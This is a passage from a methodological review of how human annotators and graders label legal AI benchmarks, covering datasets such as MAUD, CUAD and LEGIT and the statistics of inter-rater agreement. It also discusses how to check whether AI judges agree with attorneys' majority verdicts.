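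Average kappa was 0.77 between two experienced reviewers, 0.74 between two less experienced ones and 0.76 between one of each. Roegiest and McNulty cite earlier work that found values from 0.31 to 0.59 in litigation review. They suggest that "change of control" has a precise legal meaning, while it is open to interpretation whether an email is about a vaguer subject. They call their figures "optimistic" because all nine people worked for the same company and knew its definitions. Two reviewers also counted as agreeing if the passages they marked overlapped at all, even if one had marked a sentence and the other a page.

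One author reviewed all the contracts separately as a reference. The experienced reviewers found 71% of the passages in it and the less experienced ones 75%, and average kappa with the reference was 0.67 for both groups. The nine reviewers therefore agreed with one another more than with the reference, and the experienced ones were no closer to it than the others. Part of the gap may come from the rules, because the author could go back and change earlier decisions and the nine could not, which all of them said was not how they normally worked. Graders of AI answers should probably be free to revise their marks too, since a problem they first notice in a late answer may also be present in earlier ones.

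### From relevance to legal correctness

Judging relevance is easier than judging whether an AI has applied the law correctly. A reviewer looking for shop promotions can usually find everything needed in the document and the guidelines, whereas the fault in the removal answer is something it leaves out. The reviewer can also be sure that the senior lawyer's view of relevance is the one to follow, because it defines the task, but a senior partner who thinks that the Nebraska company can remove the case is wrong about the law.

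The result on the accounting request partly carries over. A rubric that spells out the forum-defendant rule would probably help a library student, as the list of key terms did, but only with mistakes its author foresaw. Suppose another answer correctly says that the company is not allowed to remove the case, but wrongly tells the supplier that the 30 days for objecting run from the start of the lawsuit rather than from the notice of removal. A student checking only for the forum-defendant rule would pass that answer.

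Graders probably also agree less on hard answers, as reviewers did on hard documents, because application errors are among the hardest to spot. A kappa calculated over easy and hard answers together may then look respectable because the graders agreed on the easy ones. If a specialist has checked some of the answers, reporting agreement separately for those where the specialist overruled a grader is more informative.

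Graders' false alarms need checking too, especially when real errors are rare. In 2009, TREC's reviewers judged 1,500 documents from a collection of 6.9 million for a request about memory-loss lawsuits. The estimated number of relevant documents in the collection was about 95 based on earlier judgments, but 26,404 based on the new ones. More than 24,000 of these came from three documents, each of which represented about 8,000 others that nobody had read. Hedin and colleagues examined the three and found that each appeared to have been marked relevant by mistake, by a different reviewer. False alarms can inflate the reported error rate of a good legal AI system in the same way, though on a smaller scale.

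## Student labels checked by lawyers: how legal datasets are built

TREC's senior lawyers reviewed only the verdicts that a team appealed. For some legal datasets, by contrast, a lawyer checks every label that a student produces. The checked labels, called gold labels, become the answer key for testing AI systems, so if the lawyer misses a mistake, a system that gets the law right is marked wrong.

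### MAUD, a dataset of merger agreements

*MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most heavily checked of these datasets, which covers 152 agreements to buy US public companies. Annotators found the key clauses in each agreement and answered multiple-choice questions about them that a merger lawyer had designed for an American Bar Association study. Several questions concern the "material adverse effect" clause, which defines how much harm the target company must suffer before the buyer can withdraw. For one of these, annotators chose whether the clause covers events that "would" be expected to cause such harm or events that "could". A buyer who wants to withdraw is better off with "could".

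Each law student trained for 70 to 100 hours, attending lectures by merger lawyers, passing quizzes and reading a handbook. The students then worked in teams of three and settled each label by consensus. If a team couldn't agree, it passed the question to an experienced merger lawyer. A merger lawyer also reviewed every label the students had agreed on and could refer hard questions to a panel of three to five experts.

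The students had been trained and had discussed each label with two colleagues, but the reviewing lawyers still reported agreeing with them only about 80% of the time. The remaining 20% or so is close to the 19.4% of gold labels that the LAMUS team judged wrong in its student-labelled Texas cases.

The 80% is only the lawyers' own estimate, because the team did not keep the records needed to calculate an agreement statistic. If each student had written down a label before the discussion, the team could have measured agreement with very little extra work. The reviewing lawyers would also have known which labels the students disagreed on.

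The best evidence on the quality of the finished labels comes from a merger attorney who had not worked on the project. The attorney answered the questions on material adverse effects, one of the hardest categories, for ten randomly chosen contracts and disagreed with 3 of the 440 gold labels. After discussing them with the annotation team, the attorney withdrew all three objections.

The withdrawals deserve little weight, since the team was defending its own work. But even if all three objections were right, the error rate would be 0.7%, with an upper limit of about 2% on a 95% interval. The true limit is somewhat higher, because the labels came from ten contracts. Agreement was roughly 80% before the lawyers' review and 99.3% after it, which suggests that the review corrected a lot of mistakes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 80% covers every category and includes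 the choice of text as well as the answers. Many of the questions also have one dominant answer, which makes it easier for two lawyers to agree.

### CUAD and the clauses that everyone missed

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) earlier used much the same arrangement for a simpler task. Students marked 41 kinds of clause, such as liability caps and non-compete terms, in 510 commercial contracts. They had the same 70 to 100 hours of training and more than 100 pages of rules.

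CUAD's process includes a check for missed clauses that MAUD doesn't describe. After labelling the contracts, the students searched them by keyword for clauses they had missed. They then exported the labelled clauses into a report for each category and highlighted any label they doubted, and experienced attorneys reviewed the reports. Attorneys who read only these reports couldn't see a clause that every student had overlooked, so the team used eBrevia, a contract review program, to suggest more clauses. Attorneys and students checked the suggestions, added the correct ones, and repeated the process until all or nearly all of the program's remaining suggestions were wrong.

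This catches shared omissions unless the software makes the same ones, as it might when a clause is oddly worded. The fault in the removal answer is also an omission, so graders of legal AI could use a similar method. Software could list the exceptions to every rule an answer relies on, and the grader would have to say whether each one applies.

Researchers still test models against CUAD's labels. One such study, *ContractEval* (2025), cites the students' training as ensuring a high level of accuracy. But hours of training don't show how accurate the labels are, and Hendrycks and colleagues report no agreement statistic for them. *ContractEval* also describes its task as identifying legal risk. Hendrycks and colleagues place finding clauses at the lowest level of contract review and assessing their risk at the highest, which is done by partners and experienced in-house lawyers. Matching CUAD's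 labels therefore shows that a model can find the clauses a lawyer ought to read, but not that it can assess their risk.

Both teams valued their work at $500 an hour. For CUAD, people reviewed each of 9,283 pages at least four times, taking 5 to 10 minutes each time. That work would cost between $1.5 million and $3.1 million, and the paper gives "over $2 million" as a conservative estimate. MAUD took more than 10,000 hours, valued at over $5 million, or about 13 minutes and $105 for each of its 47,457 annotations. These figures reflect what a law firm would charge for the same hours. MAUD's 36 annotators were unpaid volunteers, and most projects would pay students far less than $500 an hour.

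### Datasets with lighter checking

Few teams can afford a lawyer for every label. For *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus*, Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016) used ten law students to label 115 privacy policies, with three students labelling each policy independently. Each policy took a student 72 minutes on average, which adds up to about 414 hours of student time. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), ranged from 0.91 for statements about "Do Not Track" signals to 0.49 for a catch-all "other" category, with 0.55 for how long a company keeps data.

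Statements about "Do Not Track" nearly always contain that phrase, which probably explains the high figure. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading the kappas in the usual way. The kappas measure whether students found the same category in the same paragraph, but the students' task was to mark particular phrases and describe them in detail.

An automatic procedure then merged the students' labels by majority vote. When a detail had no majority, the procedure recorded it as "unspecified", which happened in about a third of mergers. But the students also used "unspecified" when a policy did not give the information, so the merged data does not distinguish details the students disagreed on from details the policy leaves out. An AI system that correctly reads a disputed detail would be marked wrong.

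Four upper-year students labelled the legal-reasoning dataset of Thalken and colleagues, reaching an alpha of 0.63. An annotator could mark a paragraph as "low confidence", and the team would then settle its label by majority vote. This happened for 101 of 2,748 paragraphs, or 3.7%. Given the dataset's mix of categories, an alpha of 0.63 means that two students would differ on roughly 18% of paragraphs, so most of the disputable labels probably never came up for a vote.

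Thalken and colleagues also checked their labels by training a model on them and using it to classify US Supreme Court opinions from 1870 to 2014. In the results, rule-bound reasoning was dominant after the Civil War, gave way to policy-minded reasoning in the middle of the twentieth century, and returned from the 1980s. This pattern broadly matches the accounts of legal historians. Unlike agreement, the match is evidence that the labels are valid, but it tests averages over many opinions and provides little evidence about any single label.

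For *AnnoCaseLaw*, Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) had three final-year law students, supervised by a legal scholar, mark passages in 471 US negligence judgments. Each judgment had only one annotator, so there is no agreement figure, as the researchers acknowledge.

The gap matters most for passages in which the court applies the law to the facts. The best models score about 55 out of 100 (F1) at finding the same passages as the students, compared with about 79 for the facts of the case. The models may be bad at recognising legal reasoning, or law students may differ over which sentences count as reasoning, in which case no model could score much higher. Having a second student mark 50 of the judgments would largely settle which explanation is right.

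In *Bridging Law and Data*, Kang, Qu and colleagues (2024) built the dataset most relevant to application errors. Four second-year law students and two junior lawyers analysed 54 scenarios in Malaysian contract law, writing out the issues, the rules, the application of each rule to the facts and the conclusion. The students needed at least a B in related law subjects, and every annotator had to pass a test before being hired. Each analysis took about three hours at 30 ringgit an hour, roughly four times the minimum wage, so analysing every scenario once cost about 4,900 ringgit.

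A second annotator checked each analysis and recorded whether they agreed, partly agreed or disagreed with it. The rate of agreement was above 0.8. Kang and colleagues chose this method because a scenario can have several defensible analyses, so two people working separately might differ without either being wrong. But a checker who starts from someone else's reasoning can easily miss an omission like the one in the removal answer. Asking the checker to list the relevant rules before reading the analysis would reduce this risk without adding another three hours of work.

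### Dropping the annotators who disagree

Leaving out a few outlying annotators can raise measured agreement. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had six annotators, a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, judge whether fictional AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. A language model had written 120 excerpts of technical documentation for these systems. Three annotators scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. One annotator scored about 0.9 points low and another about 0.6 points high, and leaving both out would have raised alpha to 0.786.

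Marino and colleagues kept all the scores to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. Another reason to keep them is that the two annotators were strict or lenient compared with their colleagues, which does not show that they were wrong about the Act. A strict annotator may be the only one who notices the breaches. In the earlier example of two students with the same blind spot, adding a lawyer to the panel lowers agreement, and removing the lawyer restores it to 100%.

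The annotators in the dataset disagreed most sharply about a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so the benchmark treats the system as very probably compliant. Removing the 1 would leave two annotators in perfect agreement and wouldn't change the label. If the annotator who gave the 1 had spotted a real breach, the label would be wrong with or without that score, but removing it would also remove the only sign of the error.

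The instructions used to generate the excerpts offer a better check on the annotators' scores than agreement does. The team told the language model whether and how to breach a particular article of the Act, and steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards a breach. Yet only 39% of the annotators' scores were 1 or 2. Either the model often failed to write the breach into the excerpt, or the annotators often failed to see it. Comparing the annotators' written reasons with the intended breaches would help to show which happened, and whether the strict annotator or the lenient one was more accurate.

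### What training changes

Training can teach annotators both law and labelling conventions, such as how much of a clause to highlight or what to record when a contract mentions a subject only vaguely. Both can raise agreement, but only knowledge of the law makes a label more likely to be legally correct. If the instructor forgets an exception to a rule, training can make the labels worse while raising agreement, because the annotators all learn the rule without the exception.

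Much of the disagreement that training removes has little to do with law. In *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?*, Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025) had pairs of law students who had just finished their first year answer 64 questions about each of 162 privacy policies. They met each pair weekly for ten weeks to find out why their answers differed. Some questions were confusingly worded, and others lacked an answer option that fitted the policy or allowed for what the law presumes when a contract is silent. The researchers rewrote these questions until disagreements stopped falling. They corrected the few remaining differences that were mistakes. Most of the others came from ambiguous clauses or hard questions on which lawyers could reasonably disagree, and the researchers kept those in the data.

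Rewriting a question this way makes the answers easier to interpret, but it doesn't teach anyone law. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein also found higher kappas on questions the students felt more confident about. That suggests the students could tell which questions were hard, but not that their confident answers were correct.

Direct comparisons of annotators before and after training are rare. Thalken and colleagues tracked agreement from week to week but had no answer key to check whether accuracy rose with it. In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon report two studies of students working on cases about the right to a fair trial. In one, 27 final-year law students matched passages of the court's legal reasoning to the elements of a formal model of that right, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57. In the other, 41 law and computer science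 students read only the facts and predicted whether the court had found a violation. Kappa was much lower, at 0.26 for the students given the model and 0.24 for the rest.

Mumford and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to more thorough training in the study with the higher kappa. Training may have helped, but predicting a judgment from the facts is also much harder than labelling reasoning the court has already written out. The students who labelled the reasoning also discussed their work after every hour, which can raise agreement even if nobody learns any law. Having already studied European human rights law made hardly any difference to their agreement, with kappas of 0.60 for students who had taken it and 0.58 for those who had not.

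The prediction study is more revealing because the students' answers could be checked against the court's actual decisions. Halfway through, the students spent an hour on eight practice cases whose outcomes they could see. Afterwards they were slightly more accurate, but their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.27 to 0.21. The changes are small and the cases before and after were not cleanly separated, so this is weak evidence about the effect of practice. Still, accuracy and agreement did move in opposite directions. Scores on a test of the formal model did not predict accuracy, so knowing a set of legal rules may not be enough to apply them well.

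To measure what training achieved, a project could test annotators before and after it on questions with settled answers, including some about exceptions the training doesn't cover. MAUD and CUAD both used quizzes, but neither paper reports the scores.

### How much a lawyer should review

The choice between full review and a cheaper alternative depends on how many mistakes the students share. Suppose two equally accurate students independently label 1,000 items, each with one right answer. Both are right on 860, exactly one is wrong on 80, and both give the same wrong label on 60. Each student is then wrong on 100 items, and they agree on 92%. Suppose also that a lawyer charges $500 an hour and takes six minutes per label, which is near the low end of CUAD's estimate for a page.

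| What the lawyer reviews | Labels read | Lawyer's fee | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one student's labels stand) | 0 | $0 | 100 |
| Disagreements only | 80 | $4,000 | 60 |
| Disagreements and 60 random agreed labels | 140 | $7,000 | about 56 |
| Everything | 1,000 | $50,000 | 0 |

Reviewing only the disagreements removes 40 errors for $4,000, or $100 each, which is good value. But it can't remove any of the 60 shared errors, however good the lawyer is. Full review can remove them, at about $770 for each additional error. The zero in the last row assumes that the lawyer catches every error. A lawyer who accepts a fifth of the shared errors, perhaps because a label that two students chose looks safe, would leave 12.

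The random audit corrects only about four more errors than reviewing the disagreements, but it helps the team decide whether to pay for a full review. About 6.5% of the agreed labels in this example are wrong, so a lawyer who checks 60 of them will almost certainly find at least one error. The chance of finding none is under 2%.

If a random sample of 60 agreed labels contains no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among agreed labels is below about 5%. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of that size would contain no errors only 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). With 920 agreed labels, a limit of 5% still allows about 45 errors. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to nearly 8%. When no errors are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 error-free labels and cost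 $15,000 at the same rate.

These limits assume that the audited labels are a random sample and that the lawyer's judgments are right. The lawyer should answer each question before seeing the students' label, for the same reason that graders should not see one another's marks.

A simple random sample is also poor at catching errors in rare situations. Some answers in MAUD appeared in fewer than three of the 152 contracts, so lawyers edited existing clauses to create more examples. If an exception like the forum-defendant rule matters in only 2% of items, an audit of 60 items will contain about one of them on average, and has a 30% chance of containing none. A team that cares about application errors should therefore draw a separate audit sample from the items whose facts might trigger an exception, and have someone other than the original annotators identify those items.

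## Studies in which people grade AI answers

Researchers have asked people ranging from undergraduates to law professors to grade AI answers to legal questions. How well these graders agree seems to depend more on the materials they had while grading than on their qualifications.

### Two results from the same five students

In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, four AI models each explained 60 articles of Vietnamese law in plain language and gave a practical example for each article. They did this twice, producing 480 answers. The models date from 2024, so their ranking is outdated, but the grading is still instructive.

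Five senior law students graded the answers. At least two students scored each answer from 1 to 5 for legal accuracy and discussed any large differences. Two students also independently labelled each answer for nine kinds of error. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, and differences were then settled in a group session.

For two of the models, the scores and the error counts point in opposite directions:

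| | Claude 3 Opus | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (out of 5) | 4.71 | 4.39 |
| Core element left out | 28 | 0 |
| Exception left out | 19 | 21 |
| Invented information | 23 | 28 |
| Legal term misinterpreted | 41 | 0 |
| Oversimplification | 22 | 0 |
| Related article ignored | 0 | 0 |
| Self-contradiction | 11 | 0 |
| Irrelevant example | 13 | 22 |
| Relevant example, wrong legal result | 39 | 18 |
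| All errors | 196 | 89 |

The weighting of the accuracy score explains part of this. Faithfulness to the core rule counts for 40%, completeness for 30%, clarity for 20% and the relevance of the example for 10%. The model applies the law to facts in the example, so an application error can lower the score by at most 0.4 points. The error might not affect the score at all, because the criterion covers only whether the example is appropriate. Suppose an AI explains diversity jurisdiction perfectly and illustrates it with the supplier's lawsuit, but wrongly concludes that the Nebraska company can remove the case. The example is relevant, so the answer could still score 5.

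But the weights can't fully explain why Opus lost fewer points than Grok-1 despite making more errors. Without the two kinds of example error, Opus still has 144 errors and Grok-1 has 49. Many of Opus's errors were also of the kinds that should have lowered its score most, such as leaving out core elements. Over 120 answers each, Opus lost about 35 points in total and Grok-1 about 73. Counting all recorded errors, Opus lost 0.18 points per error and Grok-1 lost 0.82.

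Perhaps Grok-1's errors were more serious, or Opus's were concentrated in a few bad answers. The students may also have been lenient with Opus because it attempted the most sophisticated explanations. The paper's explanation is that Opus did well on the simpler parts of each article, which hid its failures on the hardest parts.

To determine which measure is right, a specialist would have to check a sample of the answers, including some with both a high accuracy score and several recorded errors. Kappa cannot show this, because the students could agree on every score and every error while the two measures still ranked the models differently. The reported kappa of 0.72 also covers only the error labels, and the paper gives no agreement figure for the accuracy scores.

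The students recorded 594 errors across all four models. The paper calls their kappa substantial, but if it covers every yes-or-no decision on the nine labels, a student grading alone would have missed about a quarter of the errors that a second student flagged.

The table also shows that, in 480 answers, the students never used the label for failing to use information from another article that the text refers to. This is the label closest to the fault in the removal answer, where the exception is in a different chapter of the code. The models may have handled every cross-reference correctly, or the chosen articles may have contained few. But the students may also have compared each answer only with the article it explained. They did find 85 omitted exceptions, but many of those were probably in the article itself, since the researchers had chosen articles partly because they contained several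 exceptions and conditions.

The paper acknowledges that students may lack the practical experience to detect the subtlest application errors, but says that training and the kappa of 0.72 reduce this concern. Training might reduce it, but the kappa can't, because an error that both students miss counts as agreement.

### Students with the textbook's answers

Mishra and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.82 among three graders, who labelled the errors in a model's step-by-step answers to civil procedure questions. The graders came from a group of undergraduate and graduate students, and Mishra and colleagues do not say whether any of them studied law.

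The sample was only ten answers, or about 55 steps including the conclusions. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.65 to nearly 1, and it would be wider if mistakes in one step affect the next. The answers also came from the smallest model in the study, which the researchers chose because it was likely to make a wide range of mistakes. They graded 135 of its reasoning steps and found errors in 41. Errors this common help keep kappa high, so the same graders would probably get a lower figure on a current system that rarely makes mistakes.

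The students also had the textbook's expert answers and were asked in their guidelines to check their labels against them. Mishra and colleagues say that graders need the expert answer to detect a misinterpretation. Even with this help, grading one answer took 30 to 60 minutes.

### What a reference answer changes

A reference answer can make legal training almost unnecessary for some grading. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Two of its authors, who work at a graduate school of data science, independently graded a model's answers as correct or incorrect, using the agency's official answers and the relevant legal provisions. Their kappa was 0.88. According to the paper, these materials made reliable grading possible without specialised legal expertise.

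For example, someone asked how to measure the floor area of a storey with an open corridor, to find out whether the storey counted as "windowless", a status that brings extra fire-safety requirements. The fire-safety decree contains the test for a windowless storey but relies on a building decree for the definition of floor area, under which area is measured from the centrelines of the walls. The official answer cites both decrees, so a grader who has it can see that an AI answer measuring from the inner wall surface is wrong, even if they had never heard of either decree.

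*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's rules on legal AI, argues that the only way to find an omission, such as a missed controlling authority, is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. When graders have a reference answer, someone else has already done that work.

When graders compare AI answers with a reference answer, whether they notice omissions depends mostly on the person who wrote the reference. This works well if the reference is correct and complete. If the Fire Agency's official had missed the building decree, both data scientists would probably have accepted answers that also missed it, and their kappa might have been just as high. Studies that give students reference answers should therefore report who wrote those answers and how they were checked.

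Chae and colleagues found that an AI judge given only a short official answer tended to fail correct answers that added more detail. The human graders passed these answers, perhaps because they also had the legal provisions and could see that the extra detail was right.

### Lawyers following the court's conclusions

Licensed lawyers have reached similar levels of agreement with a different kind of help. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a benchmark built from Korean civil and administrative judgments. AI models read the facts of a case, predict the court's order and give their reasons. The rubric for each case lists the issues the court decided. In a dispute over accident insurance, for example, one issue might be whether the cause of death was external, such as choking, or an existing medical condition.

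Seven lawyers in two separate groups graded answers to 44 of these problems, with 300 issues in total. For each issue, they marked whether the answer raised it and whether it reached the same conclusion as the court. Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups was 0.87.

The court had already decided what the law was, so the lawyers did not have to. Lee and colleagues had also excluded cases that leave room for judicial discretion, such as claims for damages. The seven lawyers spent a total of 12.78 hours on the work. If both groups graded every issue, that is about 77 seconds per issue and nine minutes per answer, far less than Mishra and colleagues' students needed. Legal training still helped the lawyers follow one instruction, which was to give credit when an answer made a legally equivalent argument in different words. A layperson would struggle to recognise such an argument.

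LEGIT's point system also makes a high alpha easier to reach. An answer gets five points for the correct final order, up to two for raising the issues and up to three for deciding them correctly. Graders can check the final order mostly by comparing it with the court's. If half the answers get the order right and the two groups of graders agree on which ones, the groups could differ by a full point on every answer and still have an alpha of about 0.92. That point is a fifth of those available for the reasoning, where application errors are most likely to appear.

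A rubric taken from a judgment also covers only what the court discussed. In *Holbein*, the plaintiff did not raise the forum-defendant rule until oral argument on appeal, so a rubric based on the trial court's decision would probably have left it out. Two lawyers following that rubric could both give full marks to an answer that never mentioned the rule.

### One academic per subject

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, divided the grading by skill. Seven law faculty experts marked 189 AI answers to essay questions from the exam on criteria such as issue-spotting, legal analysis and the application of law to facts. Each expert marked all 27 answers in one subject. A law school graduate then checked all 3,016 mentions of statutes and precedents in the answers to see whether each source was real and whether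 any quotation matched it.

Only one expert marked each subject, so the study can't measure agreement between markers, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Nor can it separate a strict marker from a bad set of answers. The answers averaged about 37 out of 100 in constitutional law and 9 in civil law, but the models may have been much worse at civil law, or the civil law expert may have been much harsher. Comparisons between models within a subject are safer, because the same person marked all of them. The overall average of 25.6 is harder to interpret. In the real exam, a score below 25 means instant failure, and slightly stricter marking would have put the average below that threshold.

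The academics could also leave comments, and did so on 104 answers. About a third of the comments criticised how the answer applied the law to the facts. Giving the models the relevant statutes, rather than only sample answers, cut the share of comments about missing or incorrect statutes from 34% to 17%, but the share about application fell only from 31% to 28%. The academics were evidently looking for application errors, but there was no second marker or answer key to show how many they missed.

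The graduate found that 676 of the 3,016 mentions were false, including two-thirds of the precedents. One model, o3, produced 539 of the false mentions, but only seven of the academics' comments on its 63 answers mentioned invented sources. Comments were optional, so the academics may have noticed more than they reported, but the low number suggests that they spent little time looking up citations. A benchmark that relies on academics for all its grading may therefore miss errors that a graduate with a database would find.

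### Which answer a professor would rather give

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen US contracts professors wrote short answers to the kind of questions students ask in office hours. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons between two answers, sometimes both by AI. Each time, they chose the answer they would rather give a student, without marking either right or wrong. When one answer was by a professor and the other by AI, they chose the AI's about 75% of the time.

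The professors chose the answer they preferred, and Salinas and colleagues say they were not grading correctness. A professor might prefer a clear, thorough answer with a small mistake to a correct but curt one. The professors also had to choose a winner every time, so one answer would win even if both said that the Nebraska company could remove the case. The human answers were not the professors' best work, because they had about three minutes to write and were asked not to do any research.

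The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to student learning, which is closer to a judgment of correctness. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the human ones. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to nearly 40%, which shows how much people with the same job can differ. But professors wouldn't flag an error they didn't notice, so the low rate for AI answers could partly reflect how convincing those answers are.

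Salinas and colleagues tested whether the best professors saw faults that the others missed. They judged each professor by how well the professor's own answers did in the comparisons, and found no sign that stronger professors were more likely to reject the AI's answers. With sixteen professors, the test could have detected only a large difference. Success in these comparisons may also depend as much on writing well as on knowing the law.

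They also argue that the professors shared a professional standard, because they agreed more often than a common preference for AI alone would produce. When two professors saw the same pair of answers, they made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions and about 65% of the time on hypotheticals, which ask how the law applies to new facts. If two professors each picked the AI answer at random 74% of the time, the main model's actual rate on hypotheticals, they would agree 62% of the time, which gives a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of roughly 0.09. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore much weaker for applying law to facts than for policy.

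Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and professors from top-ranked law schools were over-represented among them. Other contracts teachers might have different preferences.

### How well law professors agree on exams

Agreement on AI answers looks less disappointing when compared with agreement on students' exams. Nagl reports a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, while that of the average of all 17 was 0.96.

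These two figures are consistent. Putting 0.58 and 17 graders into the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives 0.96, because the graders' individual quirks mostly cancel out in the average. By the same formula, two professors would reach 0.73 and three 0.81, and it would take seven to exceed 0.9. The reliability of a benchmark that uses one expert per answer is therefore likely to be closer to 0.58 than to 0.96.

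More recent figures are similar. In BenGER, a German benchmark that Nagl helped to create, three reviewers graded 45 answers to legal cases without knowing who had written them. AI models wrote 15 of the answers. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.63.

In the German mock exam, the highest and lowest grades for each script were an average of 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. This gap overstates how much two graders typically disagree, because each script had 15 or 16 graders and the gap compares only the two most extreme grades. If the grades follow a bell curve, the gap implies a standard deviation of about 1.8, and two graders picked at random would differ by about two points. That is still enough to change the order of two AI systems with similar scores if each answer gets a single grade.

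### Why these figures do not rank the graders

Putting the figures side by side produces an odd league table:

| Graders | What they graded | What they could compare it with | Agreement or reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two data scientists | Answers on fire-safety law | Official answer and legal provisions | Kappa 0.88 |
| Seven lawyers in two groups | Predictions of court orders | The court's conclusion on each issue | Alpha 0.87 |
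| Three students | Steps in civil procedure answers | Textbook's expert answer | Average kappa 0.82 |
| Law students | Errors in explanations of statutes | The article explained | Kappa 0.72 |
| 17 law professors | Exam essays | No scoring guide | 0.58 for one grader |

The three highest agreement figures come from graders who had the right answer in front of them, and the lowest comes from graders who had to decide for themselves what a good answer was. The data scientists' higher agreement is therefore no evidence that they know more law than the law professors, and the students' kappas of 0.72 and 0.82 are no evidence that students grade better than practitioners.

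A kappa for "correct" or "incorrect" labels also measures something different from an alpha for scores out of ten or a reliability coefficient for essay grades. In addition, kappa falls when errors are rare.

Agreement varies just as much between groups of graders with similar qualifications. Across three benchmarks in Nagl's survey, agreement was 0.64 among attorneys in Legal Research Bench, 0.44 among attorneys in JudgmentBench, and 0.49 among legal experts in LEXam. Agreement can also vary widely when the graders, and so their legal knowledge, stay the same. In a Thai study that Nagl includes, three bar examiners graded essays by humans and AI models with an alpha of 0.36 overall, but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit.

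None of these studies had students and practitioners grade the same AI answers. A study could test how far a reference answer can replace legal experience by giving both groups the same answers with known errors, and giving the reference to a random half of each group. If students matched practitioners only when they had the reference, benchmark developers could pay an experienced lawyer to write and check the references and leave the grading to students. If practitioners still caught more errors than students with the same reference, they would be adding something the reference did not contain.

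## Using human agreement to validate AI judges

People can grade only a sample of the answers on a large benchmark. *PLawBench* (2026), a set of 850 practical questions on Chinese law, has about 12,500 rubric items, and its developers used an AI judge to grade ten models against them. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, which has 413 research questions on US law, also uses an AI judge for all its grading. Developers now use human grades mainly to show that the judge is good enough, so mistakes in a few hundred human grades can affect every score on the benchmark.

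Developers usually argue that an AI judge is good enough if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. This argument assumes that the two agreement figures are comparable and that agreeing with people means being right, but both assumptions are often false.

### Agreeing with a majority

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Vals AI benchmark, tested three candidate AI judges. Practising attorneys wrote a rubric of pass/fail criteria for each question. Three attorneys and the three AI judges marked 341 rubric items in 45 AI answers to 15 questions. The attorneys' majority verdict served as the answer key. The last column below is calculated from the error rates in the paper.

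| Grader | Compared with | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share of failed criteria that the grader passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Attorneys' majority | 87.4% | 0.715 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attorneys' majority | 87.4% | 0.726 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Attorneys' majority | 86.5% | 0.708 | 10% |
| One attorney | Another attorney | 83.4% | 0.644 | no key |

A majority of attorneys is easier to agree with than a single attorney, so the higher agreement scores of all three judges don't show that they grade better than the attorneys. Suppose three attorneys each mark 90% of items correctly, half the items deserve a pass, and the attorneys' mistakes are independent. Any two of them then agree on 82% of items, with a kappa of 0.64, as in the earlier example of 90%-accurate graders. Their majority is right on 97.2% of items, because two correct attorneys outvote a third who is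 wrong. A fourth, equally accurate attorney will agree with the majority on 87.8% of items (0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028), for a kappa of 0.76.

The fourth attorney is no better than the other three but appears to be 0.12 better. A judge that was right on only 84% of items would agree with the majority as often as the attorneys agree with one another, even though it would make 60% more mistakes than they do.

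A fair comparison would measure the judge's agreement with each attorney separately. Drozdov and colleagues don't report this figure, but their other numbers put limits on it. If pairs of attorneys agree on 83.4% of items, the three must have split two to one on about a quarter of them. GPT-5.4's average agreement with a single attorney is therefore between 79% and 87%, depending on how often it agreed with the majority in those splits. If the judge's and attorneys' mistakes were all independent, it would be about 82%, just below the attorneys' 83.4%.

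This assumes that 83.4% is the agreement between pairs of attorneys, as the paper's table and Nagl's survey report. The paper's main text describes it as the attorneys' agreement with the majority, and if that is correct, the AI judges did do better than the attorneys. The sample is also too small to distinguish a good judge from a slightly worse one. Even if all 341 items were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's kappa would run from about 0.64 to 0.79. On whole answers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority 86.7% of the time and the attorneys agreed with one another 87.9% of the time, a gap of less than one answer in 45.

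Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys' and it wrongly passed criteria about as often as it wrongly failed them. That makes it a sensible choice for estimating a model's average score, but it was the worst of the three judges at catching errors, passing about one in six of the criteria that the attorneys had failed. The judges and attorneys also used the same rubric, so their agreement is no evidence that the rubric is complete.

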